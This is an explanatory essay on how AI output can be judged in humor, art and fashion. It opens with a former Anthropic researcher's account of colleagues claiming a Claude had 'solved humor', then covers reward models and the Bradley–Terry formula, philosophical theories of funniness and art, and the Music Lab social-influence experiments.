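# How AI can be judged in humor, art, fashion and other fields where people's responses decide what is good

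## Tasks that people's responses settle

Some tasks, such as joking, designing clothes and making art, can be judged only by how people respond to the result. On a common view, a joke is funny because of how some set of people respond, or would respond, to it. Philosophers call this kind of property response-dependent. AI systems now do all these tasks, and their developers face a problem that the makers of chess programs never had, because someone has to decide whose responses count, and when, before anyone can say how well a system does.

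Staff at Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, had a small dispute over whether they had solved humor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. He described the dispute to New York Magazine a month later, and *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026) repeats his account. When he first joined, he said, the company's internal chat had a channel with a Claude "that had been trained to solve humor". His colleagues told him they had solved it, and he wrote back, "You clearly haven't solved humor." The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, dates his arrival to May 2026, so the model was probably in use around then.

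This is one former employee's recollection, and Landymore doesn't say how anyone trained or tested the model. The colleagues may have been joking. But if they meant it, what could they have shown Coxon that would have obliged him to agree?

### What a checker can settle without an audience

People can test a claim about a program by running it. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a function that should find the largest number dividing two others. Given 15 and 20, it must return 5, and any other answer is wrong, whatever the function's author feels about it. HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI, applies this method at scale by having a computer run test cases for each problem. Mathematical proofs can be checked even more strictly, since software such as the proof assistant Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language.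 Test cases can miss a bug, but the bug is still there even if no user ever complains. Huyen then asks how anyone would define a "good" essay, and offers no equivalent of the test case.

A coat can be judged partly by tests and partly by people's responses. A laboratory can test whether it keeps out water and whether its seams hold, and the results apply to any wearer, but those tests can't show whether anyone wants to be seen in it. A chemist can date the pigments in a painting. The date may greatly affect the price, but it is little help in judging whether the painting is good. Even less can be checked about a joke, perhaps only its length or whether it was copied.

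The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, has turned this contrast into a rule of thumb, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions. Everyone agrees what good solutions are; checking one takes seconds; many can be checked at once; the check tracks quality with little noise; and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. Jokes do better on this list than one might expect. A laugh takes a second or two, and most people can say which of two jokes they prefer. Human listeners get tired, but a model that predicts their laughter can score thousands of jokes in a batch. What jokes lack is the agreement, and a faster predictor does nothing to supply it. (Wei supports the rule by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. He also notes that benchmarks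 which are hard to verify struggle to become popular, so the sample is skewed, and it can't show that unverifiable tasks are out of reach.)

The blogger andreiski argues in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* that whole fields can't be sorted into objective ones, like mathematics, and subjective ones, like humor. Mathematics has endlessly many true statements, most of them dull, and mathematicians have to judge which are worth proving. They also revise their concepts. According to Euler's formula, the corners of a polyhedron, minus its edges, plus its faces, always come to 2. When critics produced solids that broke the rule, such as one with a hole through it, mathematicians reworked both the theorem and their idea of a polyhedron. Literature, meanwhile, has standards that people defend with reasons. Most tasks therefore have both objective and subjective parts. Software can tell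 whether a proof is valid, but whether the theorem is interesting depends on mathematicians, much as the appeal of a waterproof coat depends on the people who might wear it.

### Reaction, verdict and status

Anyone who claims to have solved humor would need to distinguish several meanings of "approval". The simplest is one person's reaction, such as laughing at a joke, buying a coat, or walking past a painting. A work's uptake is the sum of these reactions across everyone who encounters it. A verdict is the judgment that a group comes to hold about a work at a given time. Getting from reactions to a verdict requires a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can matter more than one might expect.

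Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people labeled by emotion. Five annotators labeled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", and no two chose the same set of labels. Their choices included excitement, joy, relief, admiration, gratitude, desire and approval. The dataset's makers kept only labels that at least two people had picked, so the comment's official label became "approval", which three of the five annotators had not chosen.

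Across the dataset, individual annotators matched the consensus poorly. A language model that the dataset's makers trained on the consensus labels scored 0.46 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Kucharski calculates that this beat 87% of the annotators. The model had learned the rule for combining the annotators' labels, which none of them were trying to follow, so its higher score is not good evidence that it understood emotion better than they did. The labels concern emotions, but a team that collects ratings of jokes faces the same choice, which Kucharski describes as copying one named expert, defining the consensus as the target, or predicting the whole spread of answers. For humor, the spread is often the interesting part. A joke that a third of the room loves and the rest can't stand may get the same average rating as one that everybody finds mildly pleasant, so the average can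 hide a difference that matters to comedians.

Status works differently again, because it comes from acts such as a museum acquiring a painting, a jury awarding a prize or a university department putting a novel on its reading list. It doesn't depend on the next visitor's reaction, so a museum can hang a picture that most of its visitors dislike. Andreiski's example is the literary canon, the works that people in a tradition treat as essential and measure others against. Feminist critics showed how that canon had excluded women writers, and reading lists changed. On andreiski's account, this was not just because a new generation of students liked different books.

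By Coxon's account, the chat channel contained only reactions. Some colleagues were impressed and he was not, which doesn't settle who was right. To settle that, someone would have had to specify a group and a way to determine its judgment. The word "humor", without qualification, seems to cover every group.

### Predicting, producing and changing the standard

Judging Claude also depends on whether it was supposed to predict people's verdicts or produce work that they judge to be good, which are different abilities. The emotion model above only makes predictions. Plenty of comedians, by contrast, get laughs every night but can't tell which of their new lines will work until they try them in a small club.

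A developer can use a predictor of people's responses to produce new work, up to a point. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes, for example, a hundred jokes, the predictor scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The result can't be better than the best of the hundred, and if the predictor overrates some kind of bad joke, it will tend to pick that kind.

A third ability, much harder to test for, is changing the standards people judge by. Andreiski distinguishes working within norms, which means producing work that meets a community's existing standards, from working on norms, which means helping the community see, question and revise those standards. For centuries, for example, mathematicians tried and failed to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky changed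 what counted as geometry by replacing the postulate with one that contradicted it and finding that the resulting geometry was consistent.

Andreiski describes standards as changing largely because somebody wins an argument, though institutions and historical accident also play a part. That seems about right for reading lists, because the committees that set them have to give reasons. It seems less right for comedy, because an argument rarely makes someone find a joke funny. Taste in jokes and clothes may change mostly through imitation and status, but how much of the change happens that way is an empirical question.

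A test built from today's verdicts can measure how well an AI predicts what people will like and makes things they like, but not whether it can change the standard. A work that breaks with the standard may at first be received as coldly as one that simply falls short of it, and only later verdicts can show which is which. A predictor trained on past verdicts will tend to rate both poorly.

### How a language model learns from people's preferences

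No public source explains how Anthropic trained the Claude in the story, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model when nobody can write down the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) separates it from training on verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code because a program can check the result. RLHF mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

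The developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They give it a prompt, such as "write a joke about a dentist", and collect two outputs. A person picks the better one. The developers repeat this with many prompts and people until they have a large set of pairs, each marked with the output the person picked.

Next they train a reward model, which learns from these choices to predict which output people will prefer. It is usually a copy of the instruction-following model, altered to take a prompt and an output and return a single number, which is the output's predicted approval.

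In the next step, optimization, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No person reads most of these outputs. The reward model now stands in for the audience, and Lambert calls its signal at best a proxy for what the developers want.

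### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices between pairs into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of outputs A and B. The chance that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It gives one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

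Suppose joke A has a score of 2 and joke B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If A's score were 3, the difference would be 2 and the chance 88%. Training starts with the judges' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual winner. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the judge picks A and about 1.31 if the judge picks B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more.

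The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A reward model therefore doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and there is no score at which a joke starts to be funny. A reward model could rank a hundred terrible jokes correctly without its scores showing that they are all terrible. If Anthropic's researchers had watched such a score rise during training, they would have learned little more than that the reward model rated the new jokes above the old ones.

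The formula also assumes that a single scale can capture everything the judges care about, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason for methods that treat preference learning as a game between competing outputs and do without a single score. A group can easily break the rule even when every member is consistent. If one judge ranks three jokes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best the formula can do is give all three jokes the same score and predict even odds for every pair, although every pair has a two-to-one winner.

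Finally, the formula has no term for who is judging. It treats the judges as one fixed population and gives scores for that population. For example, two audiences of equal size might compare a pun with a piece of slapstick, with one audience picking the pun 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Pooled together, they give the two jokes equal scores, although hardly anyone in either audience is indifferent. If more judges are then recruited from the pun-lovers, until they make up three quarters of the pool, the pun wins 70% of the comparisons and its score moves ahead by about 0.85, even though neither joke has changed. The same gap would open if the recruiting stayed the same and some of the slapstick audience started to prefer puns. A developer could not tell from the scores alone which of the two had happened.

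## What makes a joke funny or an object art

A joke that scored well with a reward model last year may score badly this year. The joke may have become less funny, it may never have been very funny, or it may be as funny as ever but the judges have grown tired of it. Philosophers disagree about which of these descriptions make sense, and their accounts are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose a comedian tells this joke in January: "My fridge has started leaving me voicemails. It wants to talk about the yogurt." Audience A laughs hard. Audience B understands every word but doesn't laugh. Over the next year, A hears dozens of jokes about needy appliances. When the comedian repeats the original the following January, with the same words and delivery, nobody in A laughs. Did the joke get worse, and was anybody wrong about it?

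### What amuses a given group

The dispositional account treats funniness much like color. Deen (2020) uses an asteroid to explain the comparison in *What Could It Mean to Say That Today's Stand-Up Audiences Are Too Sensitive?* The asteroid can have mass with nobody there to see it, but calling it red means it would look a certain way to a normal observer in standard conditions. Likewise, a joke is funny if it tends to amuse normal people in standard conditions.

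A joke can be funny on a night when nobody laughs, or before anyone has heard it, so counting laughs doesn't settle whether it is funny. Deen points out that a blank wall doesn't become funny because someone on laughing gas giggles at it, and that a foul smell from the club's kitchen doesn't make a good joke unfunny. Nor does it count against a joke if listeners don't laugh because they are depressed or lack the facts that a piece of satire relies on.

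Both A and B may be sober, cheerful and well informed, though, so a dispositionalist can't just appeal to "normal people" and has to name a group. In January the joke was funny relative to A and unfunny relative to B, and these two facts don't conflict. Whether it is still funny relative to A depends on how one specifies the conditions. If they include not having heard many similar jokes lately, then A's silence is like a wine taster's trouble tasting after she brushes her teeth, and the joke is as funny as it was. If they don't, the joke is no longer funny, even though its wording is the same. On this account, individuals can be wrong about whether the joke is funny, and a promoter can wrongly predict A's reaction, but A as a whole can't be wrong in the right conditions. The evidence comes from experiments. One could, for example, tell the joke to members of A who spent the year abroad.

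The account is convenient for anyone who wants to measure humor, but it implies that genocide would be funny if people were inclined to laugh at it, a problem Deen takes from the philosopher Patrick Todd. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, raises a similar problem with an artwork that people are disposed to appreciate because it flatters them. The account would count the work as good even if it were bad, and if it were good, the account would give the wrong reason. King also doubts that the comparison with color extends to qualities such as sublimity. A person may need only a clean tongue to tell whether something is bitter, but recognizing a sublime landscape seems to require sensitivity and good judgment, which are hard to define without already making a value judgment.

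### Disagreement in which nobody errs

Naming the group also makes it hard to explain arguments about comedy. If "It's funny" means "It amuses us" when a member of one group says it, a member of another can reply "No, it isn't" without contradicting them. Yet people do argue about comedians, and they often feel that they disagree and that neither is wrong. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement.

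Patridge and Jordan (2017), in *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes*, describe two common accounts of disagreement about whether a joke is funny. Contextualists read an unstated "to me" into each claim, which makes both speakers right but leaves them nothing to disagree about. Relativists hold that one speaker asserts exactly what the other denies, and that whether the claim is true depends on the perspective of whoever assesses it. This preserves the disagreement but gives up the idea that a claim is simply true or false.

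The philosopher Andy Egan has developed a different version of the dispositional account. On his view, to think a joke funny is to ascribe to oneself a disposition to respond to it in a certain way in certain conditions. Self-ascription is a special kind of belief. A man who sees smoking trousers in a shop mirror may believe that the man in the mirror is on fire without realizing that he is that man. When he does realize it, he learns which person in the shop he is, but nothing new about what the shop contains. Finding the fridge joke funny is a first-person belief of this kind, roughly "I'm someone who laughs at that."

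A member of A can hold this belief and a member of B can reject it, and each can be right about himself. They still disagree, because someone who says "It's funny" also invites the other people in the conversation to believe the same about themselves. The member of B can accept that the other man laughs at fridge jokes, but he can't accept the invitation without misdescribing himself. For the same reason, such remarks are appropriate only among people who think they have similar senses of humor.

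On Egan's account, the members of A were right to call the joke funny in January and are right to call it unfunny a year later. They have changed, and there is no further question about whether the joke has. Each listener's own reactions are the main evidence, and B's silence is not evidence for A. People can still be mistaken about themselves, since someone who kept a straight face because her boss was at the table may be disposed to laugh without realizing it. Egan also thinks one side is plainly wrong in some disputes about comedy, because the comparison is so lopsided.

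Patridge and Jordan suspect that faultless disagreement is much rarer than philosophers assume. A standard example is a dispute over whether Picasso or Matisse was the better artist. They find this dispute silly, and think both sides may be at fault for assuming that a single scale can rank the two painters. The Bradley–Terry formula makes the same assumption about jokes. Patridge and Jordan also distinguish a person's response from her belief. Someone who would rather watch *Iron Man* than *Moonlight* has done nothing wrong, but if she insists that *Iron Man* is the greater cinematic achievement, she probably doesn't know much about cinema.

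### What merits amusement

Patridge and Jordan defend a fitting-attitude theory, on which a joke is funny if it gives people sufficient reason, of the right kind, to be amused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a person who calls something funny endorses amusement at it rather than just reporting or predicting it. A joke may therefore not be funny even if everyone in the room laughs at it.

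The words "of the right kind" matter because people can have reasons to be amused that have nothing to do with the joke. In Patridge and Jordan's example, Jerry Seinfeld holds a loaded pistol to Sarah Silverman's head and orders her to be amused. The threat gives her a strong reason to be amused, but it doesn't make Seinfeld any funnier. Moral reasons are harder to classify. The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that a joke which asks listeners to enjoy heartless cruelty is flawed as humor, because they have reason not to enjoy the cruelty. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson reply that a joke can be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it.

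Deen argues more cautiously that strong moral feelings can make an audience a poor judge. In 2018, students at Columbia University cut off the comedian Nimesh Patel's microphone after a joke about being both gay and Black. Deen argues that the students were oversensitive, because the joke's point was that being gay can't be a choice, since nobody would choose that much hardship. He thinks audiences can also be undersensitive. It would be hard to criticize a whole audience in either way on a purely dispositional account, unless its members were somehow abnormal.

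If the fridge joke is funny, it might seem that audience B ought to have laughed. Patridge and Jordan avoid this result by arguing that some reasons permit a response without requiring it. An overgrown garden gives its owner a reason to weed it, but she isn't irrational if she can't be bothered. In the same way, B's members may leave a funny joke unlaughed at. They make a mistake only if they go on to claim that there was nothing in it to laugh at. (A person who never finds anything to laugh at is a bore, and Patridge and Jordan think that this pattern does show a failing.)

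The year of similar jokes is harder to classify. Perhaps the joke still merits amusement and A has become too jaded to see it. Or perhaps surprise was part of what made the joke worth laughing at, and the imitations took the surprise away. Patridge and Jordan's account allows for the second reading. They note that bad jokes can become funny among friends in a bar, and suggest that the company turns features of the jokes into reasons for amusement that wouldn't otherwise be reasons. If company can add to a joke's merit, a year of jokes about talking appliances could presumably reduce it.

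Deciding between these readings would take argument about the joke, and laughter is only fallible evidence in that argument. People can argue about whether the joke has a certain feature, whether that feature is a reason to be amused, and whether the reasons together are enough. But Patridge and Jordan admit that people soon run out of arguments. Suppose a friend doesn't get a joke about George W. Bush because she doesn't know that he was famous for mangling his words. Once she knows, she may laugh. If she still doesn't, they can think of little to do except repeat the facts and add "Come on, it's funny." They concede that this is what one would expect if jokes caused amusement without giving any reasons for it, much as feces cause disgust. They keep their theory because they know of no other that explains as well how people criticize one another's senses of humor. That is a fair reason for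 philosophers to prefer the theory, but it gives little help to someone who has to score many jokes.

### The verdict of good judges

Another way to allow for mistaken audiences is to specify whose responses count. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argues that "the true standard of taste and beauty" is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, delicate taste, practice in the art, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He is trying to reconcile two common-sense views. One is that beauty exists in the mind of the person who contemplates a thing, so it seems pointless to argue about it. The other is that ranking the poet John Ogilby alongside Milton seems as wrong as taking a molehill for a mountain.

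Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

Critics have often accused Hume of arguing in a circle by defining good art as whatever true judges approve and true judges as the people who approve good art. Windsor (2023) replies in *Not Circular* that Hume can identify some good works before he identifies any judges. Homer's poems pleased readers in Athens and still pleased readers in London two thousand years later, when fashion or friendship could no longer explain their appeal. People can study works that pass this test of time and draw rough rules about what tends to please. They can then use the rules to identify judges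 with delicate taste, who notice the same merits and faults even when these are faint or mixed with others. Those judges can assess works that time hasn't yet tested.

This breaks the circle, but it relies heavily on the test of time, which is slow and not always steady. Windsor acknowledges that critics lost interest in Caravaggio around the middle of the seventeenth century, and that his reputation recovered only in the early 1900s. Another objection, from Peter Kivy, is that calling a person's sense "good" already expresses approval, so Hume may only have moved the value judgment from the works to the judges. Windsor answers that facts can show whether someone has good sense and is free from prejudice, but he grants that this leaves unexplained why these qualities make someone a better critic. Hume thought everyone would agree that they do, but Windsor suggests that some dance music may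 be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have much good sense.

Hume's own examples show that comedy is an especially hard case for the test of time. He writes that the Roman playwright Terence holds an "undisputed empire" over people's minds, but a few paragraphs later he says that French and English audiences don't enjoy Terence's *Andria* because the woman at the center of the plot never appears on stage. He explains that an ordinary audience, unlike a learned reader, can't make allowances for ancient manners.

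For Hume, the fridge joke's merit stays the same all year, while people judge it more or less accurately. But his criteria for a good judge conflict over which January A judged it more accurately. Practice and comparison favor a judge who has heard many jokes about appliances, so A's laughter may have been a beginner's mistake. Hume notes that some florid kinds of beauty please at first but soon pall. Freedom from prejudice, however, requires a critic to take the position of the audience the work was made for, and this supports A's laughter, because that audience hadn't heard the imitations.

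B may not be mistaken, because Hume allows for blameless differences of temperament and age. He says a reader's favorite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. To settle the joke's merit, one would want agreement among qualified judges from several places and decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that scholars dispute whether Hume had in mind real critics or ideal ones who would never disagree. If he meant ideal critics, agreement among real judges may not be enough, and nobody can assemble a panel of ideal ones.

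### What an art world confers

Whether an object is art is a different question from whether it is good. The first question became pressing when museums began to show objects that looked just like the ones in shops. In 1964 the philosopher Arthur Danto, with Andy Warhol's copies of Brillo cartons in mind, argued that such works are art because of an "artworld," a background of theory and history that nobody can see by looking at the cartons. Danto also held that all artworks have meanings. When the philosopher George Dickie offered counterexamples, Danto found meanings for those too. The essay *Art* calls this reply inadequate, and argues that any function of art broad enough to cover both traditional and avant-garde works is likely to cover things that aren't art, or to be too vague to help.

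In 1974 Dickie defined a work of art as an artifact on which someone acting for the art world has conferred the status of a candidate for appreciation. Richard Wollheim objected with a dilemma, which *Solving Wollheim's Dilemma* (Fokt, 2013) reconstructs. If the art world's representatives have reasons for choosing an object, those reasons explain why it is art, and conferring the status adds nothing. If they have no reasons, their choice is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why anyone should respect it.

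Dickie protested that he had meant an informal cultural practice, not officials who hold meetings and keep records. He also revised his definition, so that a work of art is an artifact of a kind that people create to present to an art-world public. The new definition no longer requires anyone to confer status, but Fokt thinks Wollheim could still ask whether artists have reasons for presenting their novels and not their shopping lists.

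Fokt accepts that the art world has reasons for counting things as art but denies that this makes the art world redundant. People in today's art world believe that being beautiful counts toward being art and that being made on a Thursday doesn't. These shared beliefs make a feature of an object a reason to count it as art, and they differ from one period to another. Kandinsky's abstract painting *Circles in a Circle* is art now but probably wouldn't have been in the seventeenth century. Reasons alone aren't enough to make something art. Fokt's grandmother made quilts similar to a religious quilt that hangs in the American Folk Art Museum, but her family used them as bed throws. The difference is that a curator chose the museum's quilt and not hers.

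Wollheim could still ask why the art world respects those reasons rather than others. Fokt answers with history, which explains how people came to hold their criteria but doesn't show that they were right to. This is enough for sorting objects into art and non-art, and Fokt says that Dickie wanted no more. But it leaves much of Wollheim's objection unanswered, because foolish criteria could have the same kind of history.

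Davies (2011), in *Art, definition of*, explains that some theories from the 1980s define art by an object's relation to earlier artworks, such as a shared style. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* contrasts institutional definitions with more traditional ones, which emphasize aesthetic qualities common to art in all cultures and periods.

A museum could put the fridge joke in an exhibition on the comedy of the 2020s, but it couldn't make audience B laugh at it. If being exhibited made the joke a work of art, it would still be one after audience A stopped laughing, and whether it was good art would be a separate question. On Fokt's version, the curators could be wrong to count the joke as art if it met none of the criteria that their own art world respects. Someone could check this by reading catalogues and asking curators and critics what they look for. Laughter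 would be relevant only if they treated it as one of the criteria.

### The original audience or the present one

If "funny" is defined as what amuses an audience, A, the definition must specify A at what time. If "funny" means "amuses A as it was in a particular January," the reference audience stays fixed. If it means "amuses A as it is now," the reference audience changes as A does.

Judging a joke by a fixed audience makes sense of praise for old comedies that no longer get laughs. It also partly answers the worry about genocide. If the standard is people as they are today, mass murder wouldn't become funny even if a future population laughed at it. But the original audience soon stops existing. Nobody can test new material on A as it was last January, so a researcher would have to use recordings or find people who missed the year's jokes. Fixing the audience also preserves its faults.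 If A laughed partly out of contempt for some group, the joke would remain funny even if A later became ashamed of laughing. Hume doesn't defer to the original audience this completely. He asks critics to make allowances for harmless old customs, but says he can't enter into sentiments he considers vicious.

Judging a joke by an audience whose tastes change over time fits the way people say that a joke "isn't funny anymore." A comedian will also face that audience tonight, and evidence about it is much easier to get. The drawback is that a joke can then become better because someone has changed the audience's tastes. If a company's jokes get more laughs each year, that counts as improvement under a moving standard, whether the company has learned to write better jokes or its users have grown used to the kind it writes.

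Adding a date to every claim removes the contradiction. The fridge joke was funny to A one January and unfunny to A the next. But dates don't determine which audience a writer should aim at. A historian of comedy has good reason to care about the original audience, which someone booking acts for Saturday can reasonably ignore.

### Whether there is truth apart from uptake

People sometimes say that the only truth in humor and art is how people actually respond, so a joke is exactly as funny as people find it. Philosophers contest this, and even the dispositional account conflicts with it, since that account allows for a funny joke that nobody has heard. At the opposite extreme, robust realists hold that funniness is a quality of the joke itself, independent of anyone's mind, and that people perceive it when they are correctly amused. Deen rejects this because it would allow every possible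 audience to be wrong about what is funny, which he finds very hard to believe.

King points out two difficulties for the positions in between. First, fitting-attitude theorists have to say that a thing is beautiful because appreciating it is fitting, though it seems natural to say that appreciating it is fitting because it is beautiful. Second, some works are valuable because they change how people see everything else. John Cage's music, for example, can help listeners hear the spaces between sounds. King doubts that accounts built on responses to the work can easily explain this kind of value, because the change is directed at the world outside the work, whereas amusement is directed at the joke.

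None of these disputes seems close to being resolved, and they affect what people can prove by counting laughs. When Coxon told his colleagues at Anthropic that they clearly hadn't solved humor, he may have meant that Claude's jokes didn't amuse him, that they wouldn't amuse most people, or that they didn't deserve a laugh. A large enough survey could have shown that he was wrong about most people, but not that he was wrong about his own reaction. Whether it could have shown that the jokes deserved a laugh depends on which account of humor is right.

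## How a crowd's verdict forms

Audiences rarely judge as they would in a survey that asked each person separately about Claude's jokes. People hear the rest of the room laugh, see how often others have downloaded a song, or pick a film because it is already a hit. Seeing what others chose affects a person's own choice. This effect, called social influence, can make a group's verdict depend on who happened to choose first. It is hard to measure how much, because a record can't be released again to a public that has never heard it.

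### Eight copies of one market

Three researchers at Columbia University got around this problem by creating several audiences. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes their website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download them for free. The songs had to be unfamiliar, so the researchers excluded any band that had toured widely. To check this, they asked participants about three bands that had narrowly missed selection. Two were no better known than Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up.

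A fifth of the participants were in the independent condition and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started from zero. The songs were the same everywhere and the groups were alike, so if downloads differed between worlds by more than chance differences between the groups would explain, the visible counts must have caused the extra difference.

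The researchers ran this design twice, with different people. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the site sorted the column by downloads, which kept the current favorite at the top and made other people's choices much harder to miss.

### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

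Both of the study's measures start from a song's market share, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. For $S$ songs with shares $m_1, \dots, m_S$ that add up to 1, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i - m_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs do equally well and close to 1 when one song out of many gets everything. Four songs with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% have a coefficient of 0.25. If the shares are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, it is 0.5.

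A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its market share over all pairs of worlds. Suppose a song gets 10% of downloads in one world, 4% in another and 1% in a third. The three pairwise differences are 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, so the song's unpredictability is their average, 6 points. The unpredictability of the whole market is the average over all songs.

The original paper shows its results as charts. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the numbers:

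| | Independent | Visible counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Gini, column sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, grid in random order | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Unpredictability, column sorted by downloads | 0.4 points | 1.27 points |

In the sorted column, a song's share typically differed between two worlds by 1.27 points, which is around 60% of the average share (about 2.1% with 48 songs). The independent figures aren't zero because even two groups that see no counts will differ somewhat by chance.

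Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs in the independent condition rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In an essay about the experiment, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts cites "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th in the independent condition, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five of the independent condition had only a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

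### Popularity without influence as "quality"

The researchers define a song's "quality" as its popularity in the independent condition, and they acknowledge that this reflects both the song's own characteristics and participants' existing tastes. Like the dispositional account of funniness, this measure is relative to a group and a set of conditions, in this case mostly users of a teen website called Bolt who can't see what anyone else has done. By this definition, the group as a whole can't be wrong about a song. The experiment can therefore show that a crowd departed from what similar people chose on their own, but not that it overlooked a song that deserved better in Hume's sense.

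The median participant played one song, chosen from the names alone, and downloaded none. A song called "Robert Downey Jr." may well attract clicks that have little to do with the music. Krumme and colleagues therefore separate a song's appeal, the chance that someone plays it, from the chance that they download it after hearing it. The two were almost unrelated in experiment 2's independent condition. Market share combines them, so a song with a good title and an ordinary tune could rank high for "quality".

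The ranking is also noisy. In experiment 1, the independent group made 1,578 downloads, about 33 per song, which is too few to rank the middle songs reliably. Some of Lockdown's movement may therefore reflect uncertainty about its original position. The audience also changed between experiments, from 36% women in experiment 1 to 74% in experiment 2. Salganik and colleagues expect that another population would have produced different hits but similar amounts of inequality and unpredictability. That seems plausible to me as a general pattern, though they didn't test it.

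### Whether influence changes taste or attention

Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts affected which songs people tried, and not how much they liked them. In their model, which Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, restate in a simple form, the chance that the next listener tries song $i$ is

$$P(\text{try } i) = \frac{v_i\,(a_i + d_i)}{\sum_j v_j\,(a_j + d_j)}$$

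Here $v_i$ is the visibility of the song's place on the screen, $a_i$ is the appeal of its name and $d_i$ is its download count so far. A listener who has heard the song downloads it with a fixed probability $q_i$, regardless of how many others have downloaded it. Each download raises $d_i$, which makes later listeners more likely to try the song, so an early lead gained by luck tends to grow. These rules were enough to reproduce the inequality and unpredictability of both experiments fairly closely.

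Krumme and colleagues ran the model of experiment 2 for 100,000 listens instead of 2,500. In markets without download counts, unpredictability fell to about 1% of its earlier value, as expected of sampling noise. In markets with counts, it fell only from about 1.2 points to 0.83. But the counts did lead listeners to songs they liked, so they downloaded 51 songs for every 100 they tried, compared with 39 without counts.

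A study with only ten songs supports the idea that social influence works by directing people's attention. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants had time to try every song and that the researchers found no effect of social influence.

Other experiments disagree on whether vote counts change people's preferences. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) asked people to recommend science stories from a list of 100. People recommended 50% of the stories they opened when they saw no vote counts and 66% when they did. Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts changed people's preferences, but people who saw counts also opened fewer stories, and may have opened the ones they would have liked anyway. In a similar experiment, Abeliuk and colleagues found no sign that counts or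 position affected whether people recommended a story after opening it.

In a wine tasting by Willer and colleagues, participants saw four fake ratings before giving their own. Two of the wines were identical, but about 66% of participants (with ties split evenly) preferred the one the fake raters had praised. They may have perceived a difference in taste or just gone along with the others. None of these experiments used jokes, and people in a comedy club can't hear a joke separately from the crowd's laughter.

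### Turning the chart upside down

If early luck can make a song popular, a false report of popularity might do the same. Salganik and Watts tested this in 2008 with 12,207 participants. They let download counts build up, then in two worlds swapped the most popular song's count with the least popular song's, the second's with the 47th's, and so on. Later participants in those worlds saw the false chart.

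For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs tended to recover, so the chart didn't stay fully inverted. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs, presumably because they followed the chart to songs they didn't like.

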